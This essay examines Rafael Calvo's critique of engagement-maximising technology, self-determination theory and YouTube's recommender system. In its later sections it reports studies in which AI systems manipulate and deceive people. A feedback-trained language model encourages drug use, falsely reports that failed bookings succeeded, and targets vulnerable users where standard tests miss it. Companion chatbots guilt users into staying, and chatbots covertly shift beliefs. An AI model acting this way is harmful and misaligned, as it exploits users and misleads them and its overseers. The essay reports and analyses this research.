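# Rafael A. Calvo's critique of engagement-maximising technology and the attention economy

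## Calvo's work and how the critique developed

Rafael A. Calvo, a professor of design engineering at Imperial College London, argues that engineers should not optimise digital and AI systems to capture users' time and attention. In Calvo's view, this treats users as a resource and can harm their wellbeing and their autonomy, which here means acting willingly and in line with one's own goals and values. Calvo developed the argument over several years in papers, essays and talks, most of them with the designer Dorian Peters.

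Calvo began as a computer scientist. The biography in MIT Media Lab's *Rafael Calvo on Positive Computing Part 1* lists posts at Carnegie Mellon University and the Universidad Nacional de Rosario in Argentina, and consulting work for internet projects in four countries. At the University of Sydney, Calvo directed a laboratory for wellbeing technology and worked on learning technologies and affective computing, the study of how computers can detect and express emotion. In July 2019 Calvo moved to Imperial's Dyson School of Design Engineering, and also became a co-lead at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which studies the effects of AI. The change of discipline fits Calvo's critique. In *XAI*, the abstract of a talk at Imperial, Calvo contrasted computer science, where technology is the goal, with design engineering, where it is only a means to human ends.

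Peters, a user experience specialist, co-wrote nearly all of Calvo's work relevant to the critique. The psychologist Richard Ryan joined them for the papers on motivation and autonomy, and the philosopher Karina Vold for a 2020 book chapter on AI. Stephen Cave of the Leverhulme Centre co-wrote a proposal on impact assessment, and John C. Havens, who ran an ethics initiative for engineers, co-wrote a 2019 essay that states the critique most concisely.

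### The business of attention

A service such as YouTube can be free to viewers because advertisers pay for it. Each hour of viewing gives the company more places to put advertisements and more data about the viewer, which helps it aim advertisements and so charge more for them. The market in which services gather and sell attention is called the attention economy. In their 2020 chapter *Supporting human autonomy in AI systems*, Calvo, Peters and colleagues describe it as a production process that turns users' data and attention into hours of engagement and user profiles, which companies sell to advertisers. Because the advertisers are the real customers, a company has to serve its users' interests only as far as that helps it serve the advertisers.

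In the technology industry, engagement means measured use: time spent, clicks, likes and return visits. Engagement optimisation means designing or training a system to raise those numbers. Companies have described the practice more favourably. In *You know what’s cool?*, Cristos Goodrow, YouTube's vice president of engineering, explained that the company had stopped relying on view counts because time spent watching was a better guide to whether a viewer had really enjoyed a video (Goodrow, 2017). This is reasonable, since a misleading title can win a click, and a view count records that click as a success even if the viewer leaves after ten seconds. But watch time is also roughly what a company has to sell, so the company has little reason to look for cases where more watching does not benefit the viewer.

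Calvo uses self-determination theory (SDT), a theory of motivation and wellbeing that Ryan developed with Edward Deci, to identify what the measure leaves out. According to SDT, people fare well only when they satisfy three basic psychological needs. Autonomy is the need to act willingly, and a person who gladly relies on others still has it. Competence is the need to feel effective, and relatedness is the need for connection with other people. A count of hours doesn't measure any of these. Server logs will show the same figure for a person who spends three hours on guitar lessons and one who spends three hours putting off sleep.

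Calvo, Peters, Vold and Ryan point to alternatives to the advertising model, including subscriptions, social enterprises and companies whose charters balance profit with a public purpose. A subscription business still gains when customers come back, so changing the revenue model would probably weaken the incentive to chase engagement but not remove it.

### Positive computing

Little of this criticism appeared at first. In December 2013 Calvo and Peters wrote an opinion article for a magazine of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE). They complained that the industry judged its products by whatever it could easily count, such as productivity, computing power or lower cost. People value these things because they expect them to make life happier, so each is a proxy for happiness. Wealth is a familiar proxy, but economists had found that once a society has met its modest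 needs, more money adds little to its happiness.

Calvo and Peters then asked why thirty years of computers had not brought unprecedented wellbeing. They allowed that people might have a natural level of happiness that nothing can raise for long, or that technology's harms might cancel its benefits. But they suspected that technology had done less than it could because engineers had never made wellbeing part of the design. They had no test to distinguish these explanations, and the article is best read as a research programme.

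The programme covered three ways of designing software for wellbeing. Designers could treat an obstacle to wellbeing as an error, as they already treat a confusing menu. If an evaluation found that part of Facebook's interface encouraged bullying, for example, that would be grounds for a redesign. They could also add a feature that supports wellbeing, such as a button for thanking someone, since expressing gratitude tends to raise wellbeing. Or they could build a whole application around a goal like resilience or mindfulness. Such applications were already common, but they reach only people who look for them. Calvo and Peters hoped for more from everyday products, and imagined Microsoft, Facebook and Apple routinely testing their designs for psychological effects.

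Calvo and Peters took a friendly tone towards the industry. They presented nudges (small changes in how a choice appears that steer people towards one option) as a way to help users make healthier decisions. They remarked that the same techniques can serve profit, but did not develop the point.

They called the field positive computing, a term they credited to Tomas Sander, who had suggested it in a 2011 book for psychologists. A year later, *Positive computing* (Calvo and Peters, 2014) covered the field at book length, with chapters on positive emotions, self-compassion, mindfulness, empathy and altruism, and a last chapter of caveats. In the chapter "Motivation, engagement, and flow", engagement is the psychologists' term for a desirable state of absorbed involvement in an activity, which need not be related to the hours a platform records. The two senses were easy to confuse in 2014. In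 an endorsement of the book, the design theorist Don Norman praised Calvo and Peters for showing how technology could create "more engagement and pleasure". Calvo and Peters still state on their website their founding belief that all technologies should support psychological wellbeing.

Calvo presented the programme at the MIT Media Lab in September 2015, at the invitation of Rosalind Picard, a pioneer of affective computing. His abstract orders the qualities a designer might support by how far they extend beyond the self, from motivation and mindfulness, through empathy, to altruism. It doesn't mention advertising or business models. Apart from a 2015 article on Facebook's experiment with its users' emotions, Calvo's public arguments until then had mainly concerned a benefit that engineers were failing to provide.

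### The responsibility of engineers

By the end of 2017 the subject had become what engineers owe to the public. The IEEE had brought together some 250 specialists from engineering, law, philosophy and other fields to write ethical guidelines for autonomous and intelligent systems. Calvo and Peters, who took part, presented the result to general readers in *Report Offers Guidelines for Ethics of Technology Design* (2017). Near the beginning, they asked whether it is acceptable to manipulate people's emotions if this makes them happier. A designer could have read their 2013 programme as encouragement to do this.

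One of the guidelines' five principles was to use established measures of wellbeing, but the article focused more on responsibility. Calvo and Peters hoped the guidelines would break down a "protective wall of specialisation" behind which technologists could ignore their work's effects on society. The guidelines recommended admitting ignorance about how years of talking to Siri or Alexa might change the way children deal with people, and learning to detect harm and shut a system down if harm appeared. Calvo and Peters doubted that this would be easy, and gave the example of parents trying to forbid a child to watch YouTube.

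Autonomy became more prominent in Calvo's work at about the same time. *Human Autonomy in AI Systems* (Calvo, Peters and Ryan, 2018), a paper for Australia's learned academies, is entirely about supporting human autonomy, which the 2013 article had listed as one of several factors in wellbeing.

### The wrong function

In "Technology at the crossroads" (*Australian Quarterly*, 2019), Calvo and Havens turned these concerns into a criticism of engineering method. Havens was executive director of the IEEE initiative behind the guidelines. The essay opens at a meeting of academics advising Australia's Human Rights Commissioner. A biomedical engineer described how brain stimulation might suppress fear in soldiers. Calvo spoke about how social networks were used to manipulate attention for commercial and political ends, and named Cambridge Analytica, the consultancy that had exploited Facebook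 users' data in election campaigns.

Calvo and Havens observe that engineers are very good at minimising one cost function and maximising another, but ask, "what if those are the wrong functions to measure?" A cost function is a formula that gives every possible design a number, such as the fuel an engine burns or the error a classifier makes. Engineers have powerful methods for finding the design with the best number, but those methods don't test whether the formula measures anything worth having. If the formula is a poor proxy for the design's purpose, a more skilful search will find more designs that improve the number without serving that purpose.

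This restates the 2013 point about proxies in engineering terms, but now applies it to technologists, who Calvo and Havens say design their products to shape what people spend time on. As an example of the result, they give one billion human hours of YouTube videos in 2017. The figure is wrong, and they cite no source for it. Goodrow announced in February 2017 that people were watching a billion hours every day, a level YouTube had reached the year before, and the news report *YouTube showing a billion hours of online video daily* (2017) also gives the figure as a daily one. If viewing merely held steady, the total for 2017 was about 365 billion hours. Calvo and Havens are careless elsewhere too, repeating a forecast that robots would be looking after 80 per cent of elderly people in Japan in 2020, which did not happen. The YouTube error understates their own case, since the true number is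 far larger. Goodrow read the billion hours as a record of enjoyment, but neither number shows whether the time was well or badly spent.

The disagreement is over what counts as a good outcome. Drawing on Aristotle, Calvo and Havens ask whether technology should steer people away from pain and towards the pleasures that the market offers, or support the eudaimonic life, in which people achieve their potential. Hedonic wellbeing means feeling more pleasure and less pain. Eudaimonia, usually translated as flourishing, depends on what a person does and becomes over a life. A dull evening of piano scales may add something to it when a pleasant evening of short videos adds nothing. Goodrow defended watch time as a sign of enjoyment, but even a perfect measure of enjoyment would capture only hedonic wellbeing.

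Calvo and Havens present this as a choice between two designs, which is starker than necessary. Aristotle thought that pleasure accompanies activity done well, and Calvo and Peters had counted both kinds of wellbeing in 2013. A more serious difficulty is who decides which potentials are worth achieving. A company that withheld light entertainment for its customers' own good could be accused of paternalism. Calvo and Havens acknowledge that moral norms seem to vary with age, party and gender. In response, they propose open debate among many disciplines and interests, of the kind the IEEE was running, followed by changes to engineering courses and a scheme to certify AI systems. They add that the discussions may lead to regulation limiting what the major technology companies can do. None of this identifies the right function. Calvo's other work relies on SDT to identify it, which gives designers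 something definite to look for without telling users how to live.

### People as a resource

Calvo took a harder line on business models around the time he moved to Imperial. *Advancing impact assessment for intelligent systems*, a comment by Calvo, Peters and Cave in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in February 2020, compared data-driven companies with mining and manufacturing. A conventional industry takes a resource from the environment, makes a product and leaves waste. In a data-driven industry, human activity is both the resource and the product, and the possible waste is the ill-being of individuals or society. The harm need not be intended, just as a factory owner can pollute a river without wanting to. The comparison is limited because people, unlike rivers, choose to open YouTube and often enjoy it. Calvo, Peters and Cave draw a different lesson from the contrast, arguing that people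 are entitled to a say in what the industry does to them because they can speak for themselves. The paper proposed a human impact assessment modelled on environmental impact assessment, an idea Calvo also presented in the Imperial Tech Foresight talk *Human Impact Assessment*.

Calvo put the case most bluntly that July in *Next 20 years* (2020), an Imperial Tech Foresight interview on responsible engineering. Calvo said that companies that think of people as a source of time and attention to extract end up with products that serve only to maximise use, and gave as examples the recommender systems of YouTube and Facebook, which pick what each user sees next. Engineers, Calvo said, had been spending their days finding ways of "herding people" towards behaviour that suited the business model. Calvo also said that technologies were limiting our independence, which was loose wording because Calvo's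 theory distinguishes independence from autonomy.

In 2013, the critique was that engineers had overlooked wellbeing, and the proposed solution was to tell them about the psychology. By 2020, the critique had shifted to how companies earn their money, and an engineer who knows the psychology may still work for a firm that profits from ignoring it. Calvo's proposed solutions changed less. In the interview, Calvo was optimistic that companies were coming to see the need for change, and asked above all for more engineers and designers who hold to ethical principles. The proposal for impact assessment goes further because it could bind a company regardless of what its staff believe.

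Calvo and Peters have also worked for the industry they criticise. In the 2020 chapter, which uses YouTube as its case study, they disclose that YouTube's owner, Google, paid them to provide training in wellbeing-supportive design. The chapter does not give the amount or date of the payments. Ryan discloses that he co-founded Immersyve, a consultancy on motivation. The comment in *Nature Machine Intelligence* declares no competing interests. This need not contradict the chapter, since the payments may have come later or fallen outside the journal's disclosure requirements. The chapter is not lenient towards Google, but Calvo and Peters have a subtler interest in the remedy, because people who sell training in wellbeing-supportive design have a reason to think that better design can solve the problem.

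Calvo appears to have made no public statement between 2024 and 2026 on general-purpose chatbots or AI companions, the products to which others would now most readily extend the argument. Imperial's staff profile, *Professor Rafael A. Calvo*, does list work on conversational software, including a grant for a conversational agent to support people with asthma and a 2017 review of text-based dialogue systems in mental health. Those projects concern tools for specific medical purposes, and are not evidence of what Calvo thinks of a chatbot whose maker wants its users to keep talking.

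## Autonomy, manipulation and the case against engagement as a goal

Calvo's case against engagement as a goal comes mainly from two works. Calvo, Peters and Sidney D'Mello gave its starting point in *When Technologies Manipulate Our Emotions* (2015), an opinion article in *Communications of the ACM*, a magazine for computing professionals. The 2020 chapter by Calvo, Peters, Vold and Ryan supplied the rest. Neither work sets the argument out in numbered steps, but together they give these:

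1. No design is neutral, so designers have to choose what their systems promote.
2. Where a company sells attention, its users become a means to someone else's ends.
3. Where the interests of users and advertisers part, manipulation that raises engagement pays, and an algorithm whose goal is engagement will favour it.
4. Autonomy requires willingness, freedom from compulsion and freedom from deception.

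On this argument, engagement optimisation threatens autonomy because it gives services a constant incentive to manipulate their users. Showing that a particular service acts on that incentive requires separate evidence.

### Why design cannot be neutral

Facebook has to filter its news feed, because the network produces far more posts than anyone could read. In 2014 researchers at Facebook and Cornell University published an experiment on whether emotions spread through the feed. It ran for a week on 689,003 users, and Facebook did not ask any of them for consent. In one condition the feed showed fewer positive posts, and in the other fewer negative ones, while control groups lost a similar proportion of posts at random. The researchers then ran the users' own posts through a program that counts words from lists of positive and negative terms. Users who saw fewer positive posts used 0.1%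 fewer positive words than the control group and 0.04% more negative ones. Users who saw fewer negative posts used 0.06% more positive words and 0.07% fewer negative ones.

These changes amount to at most one word in a thousand. The researchers interpreted them as changes in feeling, but word counts are weak evidence of feeling. A simple count scores "not happy" as positive and misses sarcasm. People may also match the tone of what they have just read, or hold back good news when their friends are having a bad week, without feeling any different.

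Calvo, Peters and D'Mello accept the emotional interpretation only for the sake of argument. Their main claim, which does not depend on it, is that any filter must follow some criterion, just as a newspaper follows editorial guidelines, and that whoever chooses the criterion, even a random one, shapes what people see. This applies equally to a feed designed for wellbeing, so it is not an objection to engagement in particular. But it does mean that designers can't disclaim responsibility by saying a ranking only shows what is already there.

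Calvo, Peters and D'Mello conclude that designers must find out how their decisions affect people and be open about what guides those decisions. They suggest letting users set the parameters of their own feed filters, which would respect differences between people and guard against paternalism. Their general criterion for design is wellbeing, which can include unpleasant feelings such as sympathy for a friend in trouble. They also value the experiment. They want researchers to uphold ethical guidelines, but hope the controversy will "encourage rather than deter" further such studies.

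### How manipulation comes to pay

In their 2020 chapter, Calvo and colleagues judge the sale of attention by Kant's principle that people are ends in themselves and never merely means. They grant that engineers have often met this standard without thinking about it, because engineers treat buyers as ends when they make products that satisfy needs the buyers endorse. A company that sells its users' attention instead treats them as a means.

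On its own, this argument would also apply to newspapers and commercial television, which sold their audiences' attention for generations, and few people thought that this alone wronged the audience. The chapter adds a more plausible objection, which is the lack of consent. If a service does not disclose what it does with people's behaviour and data, their decision to use it is less autonomous, especially if the information would have changed their minds.

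The chapter then argues that if a manipulative technique raises engagement, it has value for the business and for any learning algorithm with engagement as its target. It gives this step a single sentence. A fuller account of the mechanism comes from Burr, Cristianini and Ladyman (2018), in *An Analysis of the Interaction Between Intelligent Software Agents and Human Users*, which the chapter draws on elsewhere. They model a recommender system as an agent that chooses, in situation *s*, the action *a* with the highest expected utility:

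EU(*a*, *s*) = Σ P(*s′* | *a*, *s*) × U(*a*, *s′*)

The sum runs over the possible outcomes *s′*. P is the system's estimate of how likely the action is to lead to each outcome, and U is the value its designers assign to that outcome, for example 1 if the user clicks and 0 if not. The formula has no separate term for the user's interests. They affect P, because people often click on what is useful to them, but boredom, habit and misleading titles also affect P, and U is the same for every click. As Burr and colleagues point out, the system learns what makes people click without learning why. It will exploit a weakness whenever that wins more clicks than offering something useful, so the danger depends on how often that happens.

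### What autonomy requires

For technology, Calvo and colleagues give a working definition of autonomy in three parts:

- a feeling of willingness, volition and endorsement;
- no pressure, compulsion or feeling of being controlled;
- no deception or deliberate misinformation.

They describe it as a foundation and not a complete account. The idea of willingness comes from self-determination theory (SDT). Compulsion can be internal, as when people say they can't help using a service or use it more than they would like. The condition about deception comes more from philosophy, particularly from Mill and Kant, who both saw manipulation as a threat to self-government.

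The chapter sorts the ways a system can influence its users into four categories borrowed from Burr and colleagues, who class trading and nudging together as persuasion.

| Kind of influence | What the software does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Coercion | Removes options or attaches conditions to them | An advert that the viewer cannot skip |
| Deception | Misrepresents an option | A misleading headline |
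| Trading | Offers something that serves both sides | A relevant article in return for a click |
| Nudging | Works on a bias or mental shortcut without misrepresenting anything | Emotional associations that make one item more tempting |

These categories describe methods, and the method alone does not determine the effect on a person's autonomy. Burr and colleagues class the forced advert as mild coercion. But according to the chapter, a viewer may accept it in exchange for free content, and designers can earn this acceptance by explaining the reason for it. A viewer who knows the terms and can easily go elsewhere has made something close to a trade. When leaving is difficult, the arrangement is harder to call a trade. In a German case against Facebook, regulators considered whether it is extortion to use people's fear of social isolation to make them accept terms on personal data.

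A health app can undermine autonomy even when it pursues a goal its user shares. An app that reminds a user every evening that they have missed their step target neither deceives nor coerces them, since the reminder is true and they can delete the app. But the chapter warns that shaming messages can make people's self-worth depend on doing as they are told, which SDT counts as internal pressure. It cites a study in which adolescents' autonomous motivation fell over eight weeks of wearing fitness trackers. Focus groups suggested that guilt and competition had motivated them only briefly. So technology can reduce autonomy even when it does not manipulate users for advertisers' benefit.

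Suppose Facebook hid sad posts to make people happier. If it did this without telling anyone, it would deceive users about their friends' lives, despite its good motive, and they might miss a friend who needed help. If users chose the filter themselves and could switch it off, the same posts would disappear with their consent. This difference is a good reason to give users control, as the 2015 article proposed. It also answers the question Calvo and Peters raised in 2017 about manipulating people for their own happiness. By the chapter's definition, secret manipulation violates autonomy even when it makes people happier.

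### Feeling autonomous and being autonomous

The definition has an internal problem. SDT equates autonomy with a sense of willingness, but according to the chapter, a YouTube user who doesn't know how one-sided the recommendations are will probably feel "highly autonomous". That user meets the definition's first condition but fails its third.

Other philosophers distinguish feeling autonomous from being autonomous. Laitinen and Sahlgren (2021), in *AI Systems and Respect for Human Autonomy*, set aside the "mere (fallible) sense of autonomy" as a different property from autonomy itself. Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025), in *Autonomy by Design*, cite the chapter as work on the psychological need to feel autonomous. The distinction matters because the studies behind SDT show that people who experience more autonomy tend to fare better, but not that deception harms someone who never discovers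 it. In that case, the chapter has to rely on its philosophical premises to object that the deception wrongs the user, whether or not their wellbeing suffers.

The chapter's reply is that autonomous actions are those a person endorses or *would* endorse. If the YouTube user learned about the selection, they might withdraw their endorsement. Prunkl (2022), in *Human autonomy in the age of artificial intelligence*, offers a way to make this precise by dividing autonomy into agency, the ability to act on one's values, and authenticity, which means that those values are one's own. Following the philosopher John Christman, Prunkl treats a decision as authentic if the person would not feel alienated from it after critical reflection. Researchers have to give people the chance to reflect and then ask whether they endorse their decisions, because watching what users do cannot establish authenticity.

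Under this test, a deceived user can feel good and still have been manipulated, as the chapter's argument requires. But the test can miss manipulation, and it can also find manipulation where there was none. A system that has shaped someone's values over years may also have shaped the standards they use to reflect, so that they endorse everything it has led them to. People also regret many choices that nobody manipulated them into making. It would be better to ask whether users object to how a system influenced them than whether they regret the outcome.

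Recent experiments suggest that telling people about manipulation reduces its effect. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), participants talked to an AI agent that was trying to move them towards a negative belief. They shifted by an average of 15.3 points on a 100-point scale, but by only 3.3 points when the interface disclosed the manipulative tactics during the conversation. Most of the agent's influence therefore depended on people not recognising its tactics. The result does not show what participants would endorse on reflection, because a warning that a message is manipulative also pushes people away from the belief.

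*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports a smaller experiment in which 53 people discussed moral scenarios with two chatbots, one of which was instructed to change their judgements. It did, and the effect grew over the next two weeks. The participants did not notice its purpose and found the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing. They resemble the contented but misled user the chapter describes, and a questionnaire about how the conversation felt would not have detected the influence.

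A more radical objection is that a person can be fully autonomous while someone manipulates them. The chapter *Design for Human Autonomy* (Van de Poel, Abou Eddahab-Burke and colleagues, 2025) attributes this view to Michael Klenk and Jeff Hancock, but rules it out by stipulation, making the absence of deception part of its definition of autonomy. If Klenk and Hancock are right, Calvo could still object to manipulation, but he would need a reason other than the loss of autonomy.

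### The objection from free choice

Nobody has to open YouTube, so people who return every day may well be doing what they want. In *AI Systems and Respect for Human Autonomy*, Laitinen and Sahlgren point out that Spotify does not force anyone to play the songs it recommends, and they find it implausible that recommendations inherently undermine autonomy. A listener choosing from millions of songs needs help, and good suggestions make it easier to act on one's own tastes.

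One reply is that companies can create the wish to return. Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021), in *Ensuring the Conditions of Agency*, describe a method from the writer Nir Eyal. A notification draws the user in, the user acts in the hope of a reward, the reward varies unpredictably, and the user then invests something in the app that gives them a reason to come back. Casinos use similar conditioning. Rubel and colleagues argue that Eyal's method creates an artificial dependency, so the resulting preference is not authentically the user's own. *Are You Sure This is What You Really Want?*, a paper on recommenders that talk with their users, extends the worry to ordinary recommendations, arguing that they bypass the skills people need to form preferences deliberately. Parmer, in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, describes a similar concern that nudging undermines a person's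 ability to reason well.

But if every habit a company encouraged were inauthentic, hardly any consumer choice would be free. The chapter's evidence concerns a narrower group, people who say they use a service more than they want to or who install software to limit their use of other software. Their repeated use is poor evidence of what they want. The objection still stands for someone who has thought about their viewing and is happy with it, and Calvo's argument gives no reason to interfere in that case.

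### Explicit goals and hidden intentions

Accusations of manipulation usually depend on intent, which a company can deny. Calvo and colleagues think it unlikely that YouTube's developers meant to radicalise anyone, though the developers might overlook such an effect if the system did well by other measures. Calvo and colleagues suggest examining the algorithm instead, because human intentions are hard to prove, while an algorithm's "intention" has to be an explicit mathematical goal, such as maximising engagement. Anyone who knows that goal can ask what pursuing it would lead to.

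This argument conflates incentive and intent, which later work on AI manipulation separates. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) analyses manipulation in terms of incentives, intent, covertness and harm. A system has an *incentive* to influence people if doing so would increase its reward in training. It has *intent* if it behaves as though it were reasoning or planning about how that influence serves its objective. A system may never act on an incentive because it had too little data or training to discover the tactic. It may also manipulate without an incentive, by imitating manipulative text. The explicit goal the chapter cites is therefore evidence of an incentive, but investigators still have to examine what the system does.

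The chapter's practical point still holds after this correction. Carroll and colleagues insist that designers remain responsible for what their systems do, and *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests foreseeable harm, which is used in negligence, as an alternative to intention. A company that sets engagement as the goal can foresee that the system may learn to exploit people, and has a duty to check whether it does.

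Carroll and colleagues also regard covertness as a likely requirement for manipulation. They call an influence persuasion if people know about it and assent to it, and coercion if people know about it but do not assent. But Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023) point out in *Strengthening the EU AI Act* that a guilt trip can be manipulative even when its target sees exactly what is going on. The chapter's definition handles this case better because it lists pressure separately from deception.

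### Evidence from chatbots

The claim that a system rewarded for engagement will find manipulative tactics was mostly theoretical in 2020. Other researchers have since tested parts of it on chatbots.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models to win approval from simulated users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, and retrained it over several rounds on thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings from other language models playing the users. They tested four settings: conversations resembling therapy, help with bookings, advice on risky actions and political questions. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The model encouraged users who wanted to take drugs, and it told users that failed bookings had gone through, because admitting the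 error brought bad ratings.

In the therapy setting, the researchers then made only 2% of the users "gameable", meaning that they would reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and gave them that encouragement, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. A company that looked at average behaviour could easily miss this. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity often showed no change. Mixing safety examples into the training had little effect, even when they made up 75% of the data. Filtering out harmful conversations worked better, but in the booking task the model stopped lying and instead began talking users out of booking.

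Williams and colleagues did not test real users, and they concede that their setting for risky advice was unrealistic. They also rewarded approval, which is only one form of engagement. But they show that the mechanism in Calvo's argument can work without any designer intending it.

Real conversations hint at which chatbot behaviours a reward for long chats might favour. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that conversations continued for more than twice as long on average after the user or chatbot expressed romantic interest, and over 50% longer after the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient. These are correlations from heavy users, who may have brought up romance because they already wanted to keep talking.

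Experiments can separate cause from correlation. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), which reports nine studies with 10,101 participants, measures how often a model uses manipulative cues separately from how much people's beliefs or behaviour change. Both measures matter here because training for engagement rewards a tactic only when it works.

In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) addressed both by studying how companion apps reply when a user says goodbye. They had GPT-4o pose as a user, exchange a few messages with a companion and then say goodbye, 200 times on each of six apps. On five of them, an average of 37.4% of the replies were manipulative, ranging from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. Some companions made the user feel guilty or hinted at something the user would miss. The sixth, Flourish, a wellness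 app owned by a public benefit corporation, produced no manipulative replies. That fits Calvo's view of business models, but it is only one app, and the audit does not show whether the other companions learned these replies from engagement data or from the fiction they imitate.

The researchers then tested the replies on people. After a 15-minute chat, 1,161 participants sent a goodbye as instructed and received either a neutral answer or one of five manipulative ones. Those who got the neutral answer stayed for 16 seconds and sent 0.23 further messages on average. The most effective reply promised "one more thing", and people who received it stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. De Freitas and colleagues report increases of up to 14 times, but the extra time was under a minute and a half. In a second experiment with 1,160 people, this reply raised curiosity from about 51 to 68 on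 a 100-point scale compared with a plain goodbye, but people's expected enjoyment of the extra conversation stayed at about 57.

A company might still avoid such tactics for fear of losing customers. In the last experiment, 1,137 people read one of the exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The average was 46 out of 100 after a neutral goodbye, 74 after a companion that "grabs" the user's arm, and 43 after the curiosity hook. The hook's score was not significantly different from the neutral goodbye's, although participants rated the hook as more manipulative. Customers seem inclined to leave over crude manipulation but to tolerate the kind that held people longest. But participants were reacting to one message from an imaginary app, and people who heard the same hook every night might lose patience with it.

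## The YouTube case and the evidence on recommender systems

An extra minute with a companion app makes little difference once, but it may matter if it happens every night. Peters, Calvo and Ryan (2018) presented a model for such cases, METUX ("Motivation, Engagement and Thriving in User Experience"), in *Designing for Motivation, Engagement and Wellbeing in Digital Experience*. In this model, the effect of a technology depends on how much of a person's life one looks at. The 2020 chapter applied the model to YouTube's recommender system.

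### The six spheres

METUX looks for effects on autonomy, competence and relatedness at six levels, which Peters and colleagues call spheres of technology experience. A fitness tracker illustrates them:

- *Adoption* runs from first hearing about the tracker to first using it. A person may want one, or an employer may insist on it.
- *Interface* means the buttons, menus and display.
- *Task* is a single thing the tracker does, such as counting steps.
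- *Behaviour* is the activity that the task serves, in this case exercise.
- *Life* is the wearer's life as a whole.
- *Society* takes in everyone, including people who have never owned a tracker.

Someone wearing a step counter can like the display and find the count useful, yet feel no more willing to exercise. A technology can also satisfy needs while it is being used but frustrate them in the rest of the user's life. A good video game offers real choices and challenges that players can just about master, so it satisfies their needs for autonomy and competence while they play. If they then find it hard to stop, and the game takes time from work and family, it frustrates those same needs elsewhere in their lives.

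The qualities that make a game satisfying also bring players back. Peters and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers switched an exercise game's autonomy feature on and off. People enjoyed the game more and were keener to play again when the feature was on. A team that wanted to support players' autonomy would therefore have kept it, and so would a team that only wanted more hours of play. Their aims diverge in the life sphere, which a company's usage data hardly cover.

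METUX includes engagement among the desirable outcomes at the levels of interface, task and behaviour, with the warning that too much can crowd out healthy activities. Peters and colleagues say in passing that a technology is addictive when it satisfies needs at one level and frustrates them at another. This definition is too broad. In one of their examples, a person becomes expert with a calendar app but feels overwhelmed at seeing every commitment on one screen. The calendar fits the definition, but few people would call it addictive. Addiction also involves compulsion, which the 2020 chapter treats separately.

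### YouTube at each level

Calvo and colleagues list something in YouTube that supports autonomy and something that compromises it in every sphere.

| Sphere | Supports autonomy | Compromises autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption | Most people choose YouTube for entertainment or to teach themselves something | Video makers may feel they have to publish there because it dominates the market |
| Interface | Viewers can skip back ten seconds, skip adverts and adjust the data behind their recommendations | Viewers cannot skip the start of an advert, and autoplay runs unless they turn it off |
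| Task | Searching, subscribing and liking let viewers shape what they get | Misleading titles lead to unintended viewing, and recommendations limit options and may distort social norms |
| Behaviour | People can learn, relax, communicate and work in new ways | Techniques for raising engagement increase the risk of overuse, and some educational videos mislead |
| Life | Some people gain an education, a hobby or flexible work | Some people have become radicalised, and some videos promote dangerous behaviour |
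| Society | People can find others like themselves and organise | Videos can sway politics and spread disinformation quickly |

The benefits are substantial. One user in the chapter earns a living from YouTube, and another takes up yoga and keeps practising. The chapter does not weight the entries, so they cannot show whether YouTube is good or bad for autonomy on balance. They are more useful as a list of things to investigate.

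Autoplay starts the next video automatically unless viewers know about the setting and take the trouble to turn it off. Calvo and colleagues think autoplay clearly benefits media providers, who gain hours of viewing, but that its benefit to users depends on the individual. Someone playing music while cooking may be glad of it, but for someone who meant to go to bed, it removes the pause in which they would have decided to stop.

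The chapter illustrates the behaviour sphere with a student who opens a lecture on YouTube for a class. A recommended video catches the student's attention, and the student may leave the lecture and lose the intention to learn. The student clicked willingly, without being deceived or forced, and there is little to object to at the level of the task. The loss becomes clear only when one considers what the student came to do. Calvo and colleagues quote William James, who called attention "the essential phenomenon of will", and infer that people have little room to act autonomously once something else directs their attention.

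This inference is too quick, because distraction is an ordinary part of life. A student watching a lecture in a library can pick up a novel, and may be right to if the lecture is dull. But a recommender trained on engagement selects videos roughly for their power to draw a particular viewer away, whereas the library did not choose the novel to distract that student. Unless the recommender's designers add some measure of the viewer's purpose, the diversion counts as a success. YouTube could reduce the problem by hiding unrelated recommendations during a lecture, though this would reduce viewing somewhat.

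The society sphere is the weakest part of the analysis. Calvo and colleagues argue that when a technology harms a child, the parent's autonomy suffers too, and that fake news may threaten "national autonomy". These may be serious harms, but the analysis is no longer using "autonomy" in the SDT sense, which refers to something that individual people, not nations, experience.

### Extreme videos and filter bubbles

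The chapter's most alarming claims concern political content. In its scenario, a user likes a slightly bigoted video. The system then recommends similar videos, some of them more extreme, because charged headlines attract clicks. Soon the user is in a "filter bubble", where one marginal view dominates what they see.

The system shows each video mainly to people who are likely to approve of it, so its thousands of likes make support seem wider than it is. If only one person in a hundred would like a video, and YouTube shows it to those people, almost every reaction will be favourable. This sorting can also embolden people who make such videos. Calvo and colleagues point out that few would hand out racially charged flyers on a busy city pavement, but on YouTube the audience is more likely to be receptive.

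They consider a more optimistic interpretation. If people who post hateful videos rarely reach the people they would offend, YouTube has in a sense reconciled free speech with freedom from abuse. They reject this interpretation, arguing that the separation is an illusion because what people learn in these separate worlds affects how they behave outside them.

This argument combines conceptual claims with factual ones. One conceptual claim is that a system compromises people's autonomy when it hides considerations that would matter to their decisions, even if they feel free. No experiment could refute that. The factual claims are that YouTube leads people to more extreme videos, that it encloses them in a bubble and that this changes their views. The chapter reports no experiment on any of these. It describes its YouTube example as "strong evidence" that technology shapes how people interpret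 the world, but the example is an imagined sequence of events, which can explain how this might happen but is not evidence that it does.

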